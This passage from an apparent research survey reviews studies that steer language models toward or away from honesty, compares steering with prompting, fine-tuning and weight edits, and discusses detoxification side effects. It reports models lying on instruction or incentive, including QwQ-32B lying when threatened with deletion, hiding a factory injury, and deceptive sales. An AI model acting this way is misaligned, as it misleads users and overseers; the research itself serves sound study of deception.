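| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Honest system prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Plain continuation | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Refusal removal | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |

Steering beat the honest system prompt in both models and fine-tuning in the larger one, but the best prompting method beat steering in both. In the smaller model, steering raised the score by getting the model to mention more of the true facts (23% instead of 14%), without reducing falsehoods.

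The falsehood column can also be misleading, because refusals affect it. The honest system prompt reduced falsehoods in the smaller model but raised the share of refusals from 18% to 35%. Refusal removal almost eliminated refusals, but the share of answers with a falsehood rose by 12 percentage points, presumably because the model now lied in answer to questions it used to refuse. The ranking of methods also depends on the questions. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the model answers falsely over those it always refuses, where they expect refusal removal to easily outperform the other methods.

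The honesty score counts omissions, which MASK does not, but it also penalises a model for omitting facts it never learned. The smaller model had evidently learned many more of the facts than it normally stated. Over ten answers to each question, the fine-tuned version gave 73% of the facts, compared with 26% for the original, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing about these subjects.

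Some of the successful methods may work by disrupting censorship instead of encouraging honesty. Few-shot prompting helped even when the examples were random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on the honesty data did. Steering experiments need a similar control, such as a random vector of the same size, to show that the gain comes from the honesty direction.

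The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger models. Plain continuation raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15 to 83, and few-shot prompting raised it to 77. For Qwen3.5-397B, plain continuation raised the score from 27 to 76, and few-shot prompting raised it to 51. The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size, so prompting has a practical advantage for models this large.

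Reranking might also work here. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. If we sampled answers until one passed this check, the odds of a truthful answer would rise by the ratio of the pass rates, 0.917/0.191, or about 4.8. For a model that was truthful half the time, 83% of the selected answers would be truthful. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the test left out answers that mixed truth and falsehood.

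### Orders to lie, and a change to the weights

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with a method that changes a model's weights without training. The weights are the fixed numbers that the model multiplies its activations by. The method identifies weights whose inputs are much more active when the model is told to answer falsely than when it is told to answer truthfully.

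The researchers first run the model on pairs of prompts that ask the same questions with opposite instructions. For each input to a layer, they measure its average activity under the false instruction, n_F, and under the true one, n_T. Each weight w that multiplies this input then gets the score

s = |w| · (0.27 · n_F − 0.73 · n_T)

The score is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is told to answer falsely. For instance, with activities of 6 and 2, a weight of 0.5 scores 0.5 · (1.62 − 1.46) = 0.08. With activities of 5 and 2, the score is negative. The researchers shrink, delete or slightly reverse the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each weight matrix.

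For comparison, they computed steering vectors from 25 such pairs of prompts and tried three layers and five strengths per model. They also tried three versions of an honest system prompt. A setting was eligible only if it kept perplexity on Wikipedia text below 1.15 times its original value and did not make the model much less honest when a prompt asked for honesty. They chose the best eligible setting using half of the data and tested it on the other half.

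The table shows the percentage of honest answers when models were instructed to lie. The first figure in each cell is for the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, and the second is for AI Liar, a set of 1,012 general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Unchanged | Honest prompt | Steering | Weight edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 / 27.7 | 66.7 / 26.6 | 83.3 / 88.8 | 87.7 / 90.5 |
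| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 / 47.8 | 81.7 / 50.9 | 78.1 / 68.5 | 90.8 / 78.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 / 73.3 | 81.9 / 75.2 | 84.2 / 72.4 | 90.8 / 79.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 51.1 / 65.1 | 69.1 / 68.8 | 53.8 / 82.8 | 72.5 / 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 / 66.5 | 92.7 / 60.7 | 91.1 / 77.5 | 94.4 / 81.7 |
| Average of the rows | 62.6 / 56.1 | 78.4 / 56.4 | 78.1 / 78.0 | 87.2 / 82.8 |

The paper's averages do not match its figures for the individual models. It reports averages of 84.9% and 79.4% for the weight edit, 78.7% and 74.8% for steering, and 77.4% and 53.8% for the honest prompt. The edit scored highest on average by either set of figures, but its lead was statistically significant in only three of the five models.

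Prompting and steering were about equal on Liars' Bench, where the prompt did better on three models and steering did better on two. On AI Liar, the honesty prompt barely helped, while steering raised honesty by about 20 percentage points. This result is a counterexample to the claim that prompts generally beat steering, but it may not extend to other behaviours. When the instruction was to give sexist answers, a fairness prompt did much better than steering: 30% of answers were sexist with the prompt, compared with 51% with steering and 58% with no intervention.

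The comparison slightly favored the weight edit, which could use any of five prompt families at six strengths, while steering had one set of prompts. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompt family contributed to the edit's gains. Steering at several layers also trailed the edit by 4 to 5 points, so restricting steering to one layer does not explain the whole gap.

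The edit reduces obedience to orders to say something false more than it reduces dishonesty in general. It had no effect on lies the model told because of an incentive. It also made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, mostly because they corrected the facts instead. In Llama, even an edit built from sexist and fair prompts, with no mention of lying, made the model more honest when ordered to lie.

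This comparison left out fine-tuning because it requires labelled replies and much more computation. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, fine-tunes one copy of a model toward a behaviour and another toward its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights to steer the original. This raised accuracy on questions with misleading cues from 66% to 76% without lowering ordinary accuracy, whereas activation steering reduced performance when it had a similar effect.

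### Poor steering or poor vectors?

Herbster and colleagues argue that the Anthropic study and AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that found simple prompts more effective than steering through a model's internal representations, underestimated steering. They attribute much of the gap to poor contrast data (the examples used to compute the vector) and poor layer choice. In *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, their summary of the work, they add that the best settings for one model do not transfer to another, so each model needs its own search over layers.

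Their criticism of the contrast data fits the Anthropic study fairly well. According to Casademunt and colleagues, that study found that a vector from a single pair of examples was effective. In one example, a model ordered to deceive admits its deceptive intent, and in the other it denies it. With only one pair, researchers can't separate honesty from the wording of that particular confession. Herbster and colleagues, by comparison, used 50 scenarios.

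The results on censored models are harder to explain this way. Casademunt and colleagues tried the single-pair method and also a vector from their probe-training data, 306 pairs in which the same statement follows an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. The two vectors worked about equally well, so using far more pairs made little difference. The content of the pairs may still matter, because neither set showed a model being honest or dishonest about its own conduct in a realistic situation. Casademunt and colleagues tried layers at 50% and 75% of the model's depth. Herbster and colleagues got their best results at 50% in a related Qwen model, but they also found that honesty peaked sharply across layers, so the search could have missed a much better layer nearby.

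The weight-editing study tests more directly how much the contrast data matters. It expressed the same kind of factual question in seven formats, built a separate intervention from each, and tested it on the other formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average honesty rate under steering varied by 29.5 points depending on the format used to build the vector. In the other three models it varied by less than 5 points. Poor contrast data can therefore badly weaken a steering vector, but doesn't always. The weight edit varied by at most 4.1 points in any model, which suggests that sensitivity to the data is partly a weakness of steering itself.

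Herbster and colleagues' strongest evidence is that their vector succeeded on tests where other teams' steering had failed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. On some of these models, the benchmark's own honesty steering did not help an AI investigator, while the new vector roughly doubled the investigator's success rate. The vector also worked in Among Us, where earlier researchers had found steering ineffective. But Herbster and colleagues changed the contrast data, the layer and the steering method together, so we can't tell from these tests which change mattered.

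Comparing the two versions of their paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. The gain on MASK was much larger with the July training scenarios than with the April ones. However, the researchers tried several contrast datasets before choosing one. If MASK scores influenced that choice, the July vector had an advantage that the vectors in earlier studies lacked.

Herbster and colleagues also compare their 60% cut in dishonesty on MASK with the 15% cut in the Anthropic study. The two figures come from different models and different mixtures of lies, so the comparison is weak evidence about which vector is better. Ren and colleagues had already found that simple methods, including changes to a model's internal representations, can improve honesty on the benchmark. A large gain over an unsteered model therefore does not show that steering beats the alternatives.

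None of this shows that good steering beats good fine-tuning. Steering did beat light fine-tuning on MASK in the earlier experiments that spread steering across layers, but that fine-tuning trained the weights to shift the activations, not to produce honest replies under pressure. Steering would have to beat fine-tuning on such replies, which is the kind the Anthropic study used.

A decisive experiment would use one model and give every method the same material. Llama-3.3-70B and the 50 scenarios from Herbster and colleagues would be a good starting point, with these conditions:

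- Steering with a vector from all 50 scenarios, and with one from the single pair, each at a fixed layer and at the best layer from a full search. These four combinations would separate the effect of the data from that of the layer.
- Fine-tuning on Llama's honest replies from the same scenarios, placed after the deceptive system prompts.
- An honest instruction added to the deceptive system prompt, which would then contain both orders. In the original test the honest instruction replaced the deceptive one, and a developer cannot always do that.
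- The honest instruction combined with steering, and with fine-tuning.

Each method would need the same number of tuning attempts, on questions left out of the final test. The researchers should also compare the methods at settings that reduce the quality of ordinary answers equally, for example where a judge prefers the changed model's answers at least 45% of the time. The perplexity limit in the weight-editing study served a similar purpose, but a model can predict Wikipedia text well and still give worse answers. The final tests should include the questions about censored subjects and MASK, with evasions counted separately from honest answers.

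If Herbster and colleagues are right, the vector from 50 scenarios should do much better than the single-pair vector and at least match fine-tuning. If fine-tuning still wins by a wide margin when both methods use the same scenarios, poor contrast data cannot be the main reason steering lost in the Anthropic study.

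## Inducing deception by steering: experiments that worked and one that did not

Researchers also steer honest models to deceive, partly to test cause and effect. A probe that separates lies from honest replies may only be detecting something that accompanies lying, such as pressure in the prompt. If adding a direction to the activations makes an honest model deceive, and subtracting it makes a deceptive model honest, the direction has a causal effect on deception. Researchers also need lies to train and test lie detectors, and steering could produce these without a prompt telling the model to lie.

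A probe tested on lies induced by steering could get a perfect score just by detecting the added vector, which is present in the activations. Researchers can avoid this by saving the steered text, running it through the unsteered model, and applying the probe to that model's activations.

### Deception in Llama-3.1-70B

Luikham tested this most thoroughly, using the instructed and spontaneous scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs. According to the system prompt, a guard failure injured a worker, and reporting it will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

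For each setting, Luikham computed one set of directions for fabrication and another for omission by subtracting the average activations for honest examples from those for deceptive ones. Luikham then added these directions at layers 19 to 32 of 80, at every token, without a gate like the one Herbster and colleagues used to suppress deception selectively. GPT-4.1 Mini rated the replies from 0 to 100 for fabrication, omission and coherence.

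The table shows the average scores on spontaneous prompts, with coherence in brackets. The directions come from the last token of the prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest deception scores for the six random directions.

| Direction | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication, instructed | 1.3 (100) | 6.2 (100) | 84.8 (97) | 78.7 (95) |
| Fabrication, spontaneous | 3.6 (100) | 6.2 (100) | 45.9 (93) | 29.0 (68) |
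| Fabrication, random | 4.1–10.5 | 6.2 (100) | 3.9–7.3 | 3.4–7.4 |
| Omission, instructed | 17.4 (99) | 49.7 (100) | 75.5 (96) | 80.6 (91) |
| Omission, spontaneous | 14.0 (100) | 49.7 (100) | 87.8 (98) | 97.1 (95) |
| Omission, random | 44.7–59.9 | 49.7 (100) | 37.1–51.7 | 32.7–51.6 |

At a strength of 1, the instructed direction turned a model that rarely fabricated into one that usually did, and its replies stayed coherent. Random directions had almost no effect on fabrication, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the result.

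Steering too strongly reduced deception as well as coherence. With the spontaneous direction, fabrication fell from 45.9 at a strength of 1 to 29.0 at 1.5, as coherence dropped to 68. The fabrication score fell because the judge checked for a false claim, which broken text often doesn't contain. PPLM's science score, by contrast, stayed high even when large steps made its text break down.

Omission scores are less reliable because broken text also leaves out the facts. Luikham computed a second set of directions from the tokens of the replies. Subtracting this set's spontaneous omission direction should have reduced omission, but at a strength of 1.5 it raised the score from 49.7 to 75.4, with coherence at only 56. The text had probably become worse rather than more deceptive. The damage may be greater than the coherence scores suggest, because the judge gave a sample of degraded replies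 an average coherence score of 50, while a human gave them 24.

The directions also worked against explicit instructions. When the prompt told Llama to answer honestly, adding the instructed fabrication direction at a strength of 1 raised the fabrication score from 0.4 to 78.3, while adding the spontaneous one raised it only to 22.4. When the prompt told Llama to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 91.0 to 6.9, while subtracting the spontaneous one lowered it to 37.8. Luikham suggests that instructed deception leaves a stronger trace in the activations, which would make its directions more powerful. The spontaneous direction worked slightly better only for omission on spontaneous prompts.

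Detection showed the opposite pattern. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed examples with a balanced accuracy of 98%, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous examples. Instructed examples, which are easier to collect, may therefore be good enough for building steering vectors even where probes trained on them detect deception less accurately.

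Llama fabricated so rarely on spontaneous prompts that the average score could not show much suppression. Luikham therefore looked separately at the 29 scenarios where the unsteered reply had scored at least 50 for fabrication. Subtracting the instructed direction brought 28 of them (97%) below 50, and subtracting the spontaneous direction brought 25 (86%) below 50.

Random directions also removed the fabrication in 35% of cases on average, perhaps because some of the selected replies were already borderline. Without this control, which PPLM's detoxification test lacked, we would have attributed the whole effect to the deception directions.

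The control could still be stricter, because the random directions disturbed the model less than deception directions of the same length. At a strength of 1, random directions raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.8 to at most 5.3, while the deception directions in the table raised it to between 7.3 and 9.1. A fairer comparison would use a direction for some unrelated property, such as formality, scaled to raise perplexity as much as the deception directions do.

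### Where to detect and where to steer

Probes detected deception best when they read the reply, but steering worked best with directions computed at the last token of the prompt. On spontaneous examples, probes that read the reply had a balanced accuracy of 93%, while probes that read the last prompt token reached only 53%, close to guessing. The instructed fabrication direction raised the score to 84.8 when it came from the last prompt token, but to only 41.0 when it came from the reply.

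Averaging may explain why a place with almost no detectable signal yields the best vector. A probe has to classify each prompt separately, and prompts differ in many ways that can hide a small signal. Averaging over many prompts cancels much of this variation, so the difference between two averages can point in a useful direction even when a probe cannot classify individual prompts reliably.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found a similar pattern in three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models to mention a subject, adopt a style, refuse, or give wrong but readable answers. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for vectors from answers that displayed it. They explain that activations just before an answer represent what the model is about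 to do, while later ones partly record what it has already written.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest how this might work for lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) examines the few formatting tokens that chat models read between the user's question and their own reply. When the prompt told Llama to lie about the capital of Australia, its later layers were already predicting false answers such as "Sydney" at these tokens. Switching off parts of the early and middle layers there often made the model tell the truth, but had much less effect when it was already being truthful. The model therefore seems to prepare its lie at the end of the prompt, which would make that a good place to find a steering vector.

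A direction that works for detection can also fail for control at a single token. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000). So did the difference between their average activations, but adding that difference made the model invent more answers instead of refusing. A second detecting direction, built from words that tend to open cautious replies, was about 83° from the direction that produced refusals, close to the 90° that would mean they had nothing in common.

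For output format, by contrast, a single direction both detected and removed unwanted formatting marks. Successful detection doesn't show whether a direction will also change the behaviour, because a probe can use any trace that accompanies the behaviour, including traces that the rest of the network does not use. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the two directions did not predict this either, so researchers have to steer the model and read what it writes.

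### A failed attempt in a small model

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to induce deception by steering Qwen2.5-1.5B and at first seemed to succeed. The steering direction was the average difference in activations between lies and honest answers to the same questions. To get the lies, Nyoma told the model that it was in a story where a certain fact was wrong and that it had to stay in character. In this setting, probes trained on one of three model families detected lies in the others with an average AUROC of 0.933, though some of these results did not hold after controlling for prompt length.

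Nyoma added the direction while the model answered questions on eight facts it knew, and counted a success whenever the correct word was missing from the answer. By this measure, steering worked on all eight. But the answers were incoherent. The model wrote "Harmony" instead of "Mercury" and "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, steering worked on none of the eight at any layer or strength. Subtracting the direction from a lying model also failed to restore the truth in all eight cases.

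The table shows how the two criteria would treat some possible answers to the question of which planet is closest to the Sun.

| Answer | Is the right answer missing? | Is there a plausible false answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | No | No |
| Venus | Yes | Yes |
| Harmony | Yes | No |
| I'm not sure | Yes | No |

The first criterion counts the last three answers as lies. Gibberish rarely contains the right answer, so any vector strong enough to make the model produce gibberish would meet this criterion, even if the vector had nothing to do with deception.

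The stricter criterion also has a gap. At moderate steering strengths, Qwen sometimes answered that it was not sure. If it still knew the answer, this was the same kind of lie as the false denials in Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues checked for such knowledge when they induced false denials in Llama-3.3-70B, but Nyoma did not report such a check.

A good test of induced deception would therefore require a readable reply that could give the user a false belief, and evidence that the steered model still knows the truth. That evidence is hard to get because researchers need to leave the vector in place while they question the model, in case it has changed the model's belief, but the model may then lie again. A correct answer would show that the model still knows the truth, but a false one could reflect either a lie or a changed belief.

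Other studies use scores that can give credit for broken text. When Huan and colleagues switched off parts of Llama, they gave 9 points for a convincing lie, 0 for the truth and 3 for gibberish. A model that wrote only gibberish would get the same average as one that lied convincingly a third of the time and told the truth otherwise. They report that the scores at the extremes were mostly 9 or 0 when they inspected the answers, so this probably did little harm. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) scores steered answers by their similarity to a correct and an incorrect reference answer, and gibberish could happen to be closer to the incorrect one.

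Broken text also affects a score differently depending on which way the researchers steer. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, such as "xhf2l1jk", and told it to keep the word hidden. They counted a reply as deceptive if it withheld the word. When they suppressed ten features (interpretable components of the model's computation) related to secrecy and concealment, the model revealed the word in every case where it had withheld it. This result is convincing because broken text would almost never contain such a string.

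Amplifying the features made the model withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, and some of those replies could have been broken. It also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had previously withheld it. Lim and colleagues tested only one strength, which multiplied the features' activity by six and may have been too high. Keeping a secret on request also need not involve misleading anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about lying.

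### Lies in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, which gives some evidence of whether a false answer was deliberate. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) studied one such model, QwQ-32B. Each system prompt stated a fact that the user supposedly did not know, such as that Nestlé has no headquarters in Mexico, and the user asked a yes-or-no question about it. When the prompt also threatened to delete the model for revealing the truth, the model lied at least 60% of the time on every category of fact.

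The researchers used 400 statements to compare activations at the last prompt token with and without the threat, and took the main direction in which the activations differed. They added this direction at layers 39 to 55 of 64, with a strength of 15. The prompt now contained no threat but included a statement that the model could always choose to lie or be honest. Steering raised the share of lies from 0 to 40%, while 8% of the answers broke the required format or another constraint.

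Wang and colleagues are only partly right to describe this as deception without explicit prompting, because the prompt offered lying as an option. In the Nestlé example, the steered model reasoned that the user must want it to lie. The vector may have made the model more likely to interpret a neutral sentence as a request to lie.

The yes-or-no format also makes the 40% hard to interpret, because a model so confused by steering that it answered at random would be wrong half the time. The written reasoning rules out random answering in some cases, where the model states the truth and then reasons its way to lying. In others, the reasoning concludes that the model should be honest, but the model then gives the false answer anyway. When asked whether Malawi is a country, for example, it concluded "yes" in its reasoning and answered "no". The researchers take this as a sign that steering can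 make the written reasoning unfaithful, but we would also expect it if steering had merely disrupted the final answer. Steering with a random direction of the same strength, or asking questions with more than two possible answers, would help to separate these explanations.

A second experiment used open-ended role-play. QwQ played a professional who had secretly done something harmful, and a user asked a question that might expose it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the replies from 0 (truthful) to 1 (deceptive).

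| Prompt and steering | Average deception score |
| --- | --- |
| Told to be honest, no steering | 0.53 |
| Allowed to lie, no steering | 0.70 |
| Allowed to lie, steered toward honesty | 0.59 |
| Allowed to lie, steered toward deception | 0.83 |

A high deception score doesn't always mean a reply would deceive anyone. In one example, QwQ played a contractor who ignored load-bearing requirements, and the user asked why a wall was sagging. Without steering, the model blamed unexpected settling of the foundation, and the judge scored the reply 0.8. When steered toward deception, the model joked that the wall was "settling into its new personality" and mentioned that it might have removed some support beams by accident. The judge gave this reply 0.95, one of the highest scores, although it comes closer to admitting what happened and is less likely to fool a homeowner than the unsteered reply.

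A reasoning model may also commit to deception well before it writes its answer. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which this happens. They kept the reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and measured the share that ended in deception. A rise of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next marked a point of commitment. The five settings, including a card game and used-car sales, gave the models incentives to deceive but did not instruct them to. The settings' rules determined what counted as deception, so the experiments did not need a judge model.

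Using only the card game, Merrill and Srivastava found small groups of attention heads that affected these commitments. They then steered the heads toward honesty in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, starting just before the commitment and stopping after 50 tokens. Across all five settings, the average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. This effect is modest, but the model could still switch back to deception once steering stopped. Starting at the same point could also help induce deception more efficiently, though the study did not test this.

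### Steering by kind of lie

Huan and colleagues also used steering to control how much Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied and what kind of lie it told. They computed directions from 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for a lie and the other for the truth, and applied them at layers 10 to 15 of the model's 32. When the prompt told Llama to lie, it still answered honestly 20% of the time. Steering toward honesty raised this to 60%, and steering toward lying lowered it to 0%.

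This shows that the direction can strengthen the effect of an instruction to lie, but not that it can make an honest model deceive. Steering toward lying at half strength lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 57.1%, which suggests that it may not. If steering had made Llama lie whenever it knew the answer, accuracy should have fallen much further.

The researchers computed one direction that contrasted malicious lies with white lies, and another that contrasted outright falsehoods with lies of omission. The table shows how often the model told each kind of lie when prompted to.

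| Steering | White lie | Malicious lie | Outright falsehood | Omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 56% | 75% | 96% |
| Toward this kind | 44% | 71% | 95% | 98% |
| Away from this kind | 9% | 5% | 6% | 13% |

The model may still have been lying despite the large drops in the bottom row. Each direction has a different kind of lie at each end, so steering away from one kind means steering toward the other. In one test, the prompt told Llama to lie maliciously about a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad. Steering away from malice replaced the insult with a flattering lie that compared the cake to a Parisian pastry chef's. Steering toward outright falsehood made Llama claim that everyone who tasted the cake had died instantly, which would not deceive anyone.

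The researchers then tested the trade-off between honesty and sales. Llama knew a product's benefits and drawbacks and had to sell it to a simulated buyer. The buyer had heard a rumour about one drawback and asked about it over three rounds. A judge who knew the facts scored the seller's honesty from 1 to 10. Another judge, who saw only the conversation, rated the product on a 10-point scale, and the researchers used this rating as the sales score. To measure the trade-off without steering, they used twenty seller personas, ranging from "sell at all costs" to one who valued long-term relationships.

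Steering toward honesty generally lowered the sales score, but by less than switching to a more honest persona. At a given level of honesty, steered sellers usually scored higher than sellers given only a persona. Steering toward lying raised the score only among the most dishonest sellers.

In one conversation, the product was a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users, and the buyer had sensitive skin. The unsteered seller first reassured the buyer and admitted the problem only under further questioning. The steered seller warned the buyer in its first answer. It scored 7 for honesty and 4 for sales, while the unsteered seller scored 4 and 3. Honesty may have helped sales because the buyer kept asking and the truth came out anyway. If the buyer had stopped after one question, the unsteered seller might have had the higher sales score.

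### Why the results differ

The table compares the four main attempts to increase lying with a steering vector.

| Model | Layers steered | What the prompt said about lying | Effect of steering toward deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 at once | Gave a motive | Fabrication score rose from 6.2 to 84.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 17 at once | Allowed it | False answers rose from 0 to 40% |
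| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 at once | Ordered it | Honest answers fell from 20% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Apparently one at a time | Nothing | No plausible lies in 8 attempts |

Differences in scoring explain why the Qwen experiment first looked like a success, but not why it failed while the Llama-3.1-70B experiment succeeded. Llama's fabricated replies had an average coherence of 97, so most of them would presumably have passed a strict test too. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even though the Qwen experiment tested only eight facts. A method that worked 30% of the time would fail on all eight about 6% of the time, and Nyoma tried several layers and strengths.

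The smallest model is the one that failed, so size could explain the result. But Qwen2.5-1.5B does respond to steering. In a small test, Galeone and colleagues raised its rate of refusing questions about invented things from about 40% to 93%, with no wrongful refusals on 15 real questions. The larger Gemma-2-9B also resisted a method that had worked on Gemma-2-2B. Size could still matter for lying, because the model must choose a plausible alternative to lie convincingly, while it can refuse every question in the same way.

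The source of the direction is a more plausible explanation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the data behind a vector often matter more than the model. Luikham's results fit this, since four fabrication directions in the same model produced scores from 40.8 to 84.8 at the same strength. Nyoma's lies came from a story and the honest answers from plain questions, so the direction may have represented fiction more than deception. "Harmony" and "Snowfall" do sound like names from a story. But Nyoma also tried a direction from a bluffing game, and it worked no better.

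The number of layers steered may also matter, since all three successful experiments steered at least six at once. A vector at a single layer has to be larger to have the same total effect, and a larger vector is more likely to make the text incoherent. Strengths are also hard to compare across models. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma-2-2B, 5 in Qwen and 1 in a small Llama model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reports weak or inconsistent effects in a pilot, and its later experiments set the strength relative to the typical size of each layer's activations.

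The prompts may be the most important difference. In each successful experiment, the prompt gave the model a reason, permission or an order to lie. Even the prompts that told Llama-3.1-70B to be honest began with definitions of fabrication and omission. Qwen's prompt contained only a factual question and gave no reason to answer it falsely. A steering vector may be able to make a model lie only when the prompt already makes lying an option. The false denials that Al Zami and colleagues induced in Llama-3.3-70B are evidence against this, because nothing in those prompts encouraged lying. But a denial is easier to produce than an invented answer, and the prompt had asked the model whether it knew.

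One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could run Luikham's scenarios on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with directions computed at the last prompt token and spread over a similar share of the layers. If Qwen then fabricated coherently, its size would not be the obstacle. They could then remove the motive for lying from both Qwen's and Llama-3.1-70B's prompts and see whether either model still lied.

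## Damage that fluency scores miss: detoxified and steered models

Coherence scores can separate a convincing lie from gibberish, but a high score doesn't mean that steering left the rest of the model intact. With two of the three honesty steering methods, Llama-3.3-70B kept a coherence score close to 90 but lost about nine in ten AlpacaEval comparisons with the unsteered model. In 2021, researchers found similar hidden damage in detoxified models, and their work helps explain where it comes from.

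### Toxicity scores close to zero

Welbl and colleagues tried three ways of detoxifying their 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- They filtered the training data with Perspective API, the commercial toxicity classifier, and trained new models on what was left. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 and kept 22% of the data.
- They filtered the outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the program returned the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score.
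- They steered the activations with PPLM.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective API.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed with the classifier, Perspective API, that the methods reduced toxicity. But when a strongly detoxified model wrote something that the classifier scored above 0.75, the raters usually found it harmless.

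When a method optimises a classifier's score, we should expect a larger share of the remaining flags to be wrong. Suppose the classifier flags 100 of the original model's continuations, 90 toxic and 10 harmless. If detoxification removes 87 of the toxic ones and 5 of the harmless ones, 5 of the 8 that remain are harmless. Lowering the score further would mainly remove harmless text. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

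### Losses that raters did not notice

The raters also judged whether the text was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt, and none of these ratings differed from the original model's by more than 4%. Yet the model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text about as poorly as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, its accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% for the original.

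Welbl and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text by the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.2, and by 0.90 on the most toxic, which multiplies it by about 2.5. A detoxified model should assign toxic text a lower probability, so much of the larger increase was intended.

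Filtering disproportionately harmed the model's predictions of text associated with women and minorities. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Of the ethnic groups tested, Hispanic Americans were the group whose text originally had the lowest loss, but filtering increased the loss on that text the most. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

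Raters who judge one sample at a time have little chance of noticing this, because the problem is the text that the model no longer writes. The loss can miss it too. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model's probability for a text is p(x) times the chance of acceptance, divided by the overall acceptance rate. That rate is at most 1, so the new probability is at least ε · p(x), and for a text of n tokens

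increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would raise the average loss per token on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. Welbl and colleagues use this bound to warn that a small increase in loss doesn't rule out a large bias. Average loss has the same problem as a measure of honesty, since a single word can turn a long truthful reply into a lie while barely changing the average.

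### How steering inherits a classifier's errors

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage in GPT-2 Medium with several detoxification methods. They measured the detoxified models' perplexity on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, multiplied it by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

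They also compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-aligned English. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. As they increased GeDi's steering strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. They used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparisons because GeDi's default of 30 made the perplexities nearly infinite.

The detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of these tweets. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less on topic than plain GPT-2's. Annotators judged GeDi's continuations more on topic half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in White-aligned English.

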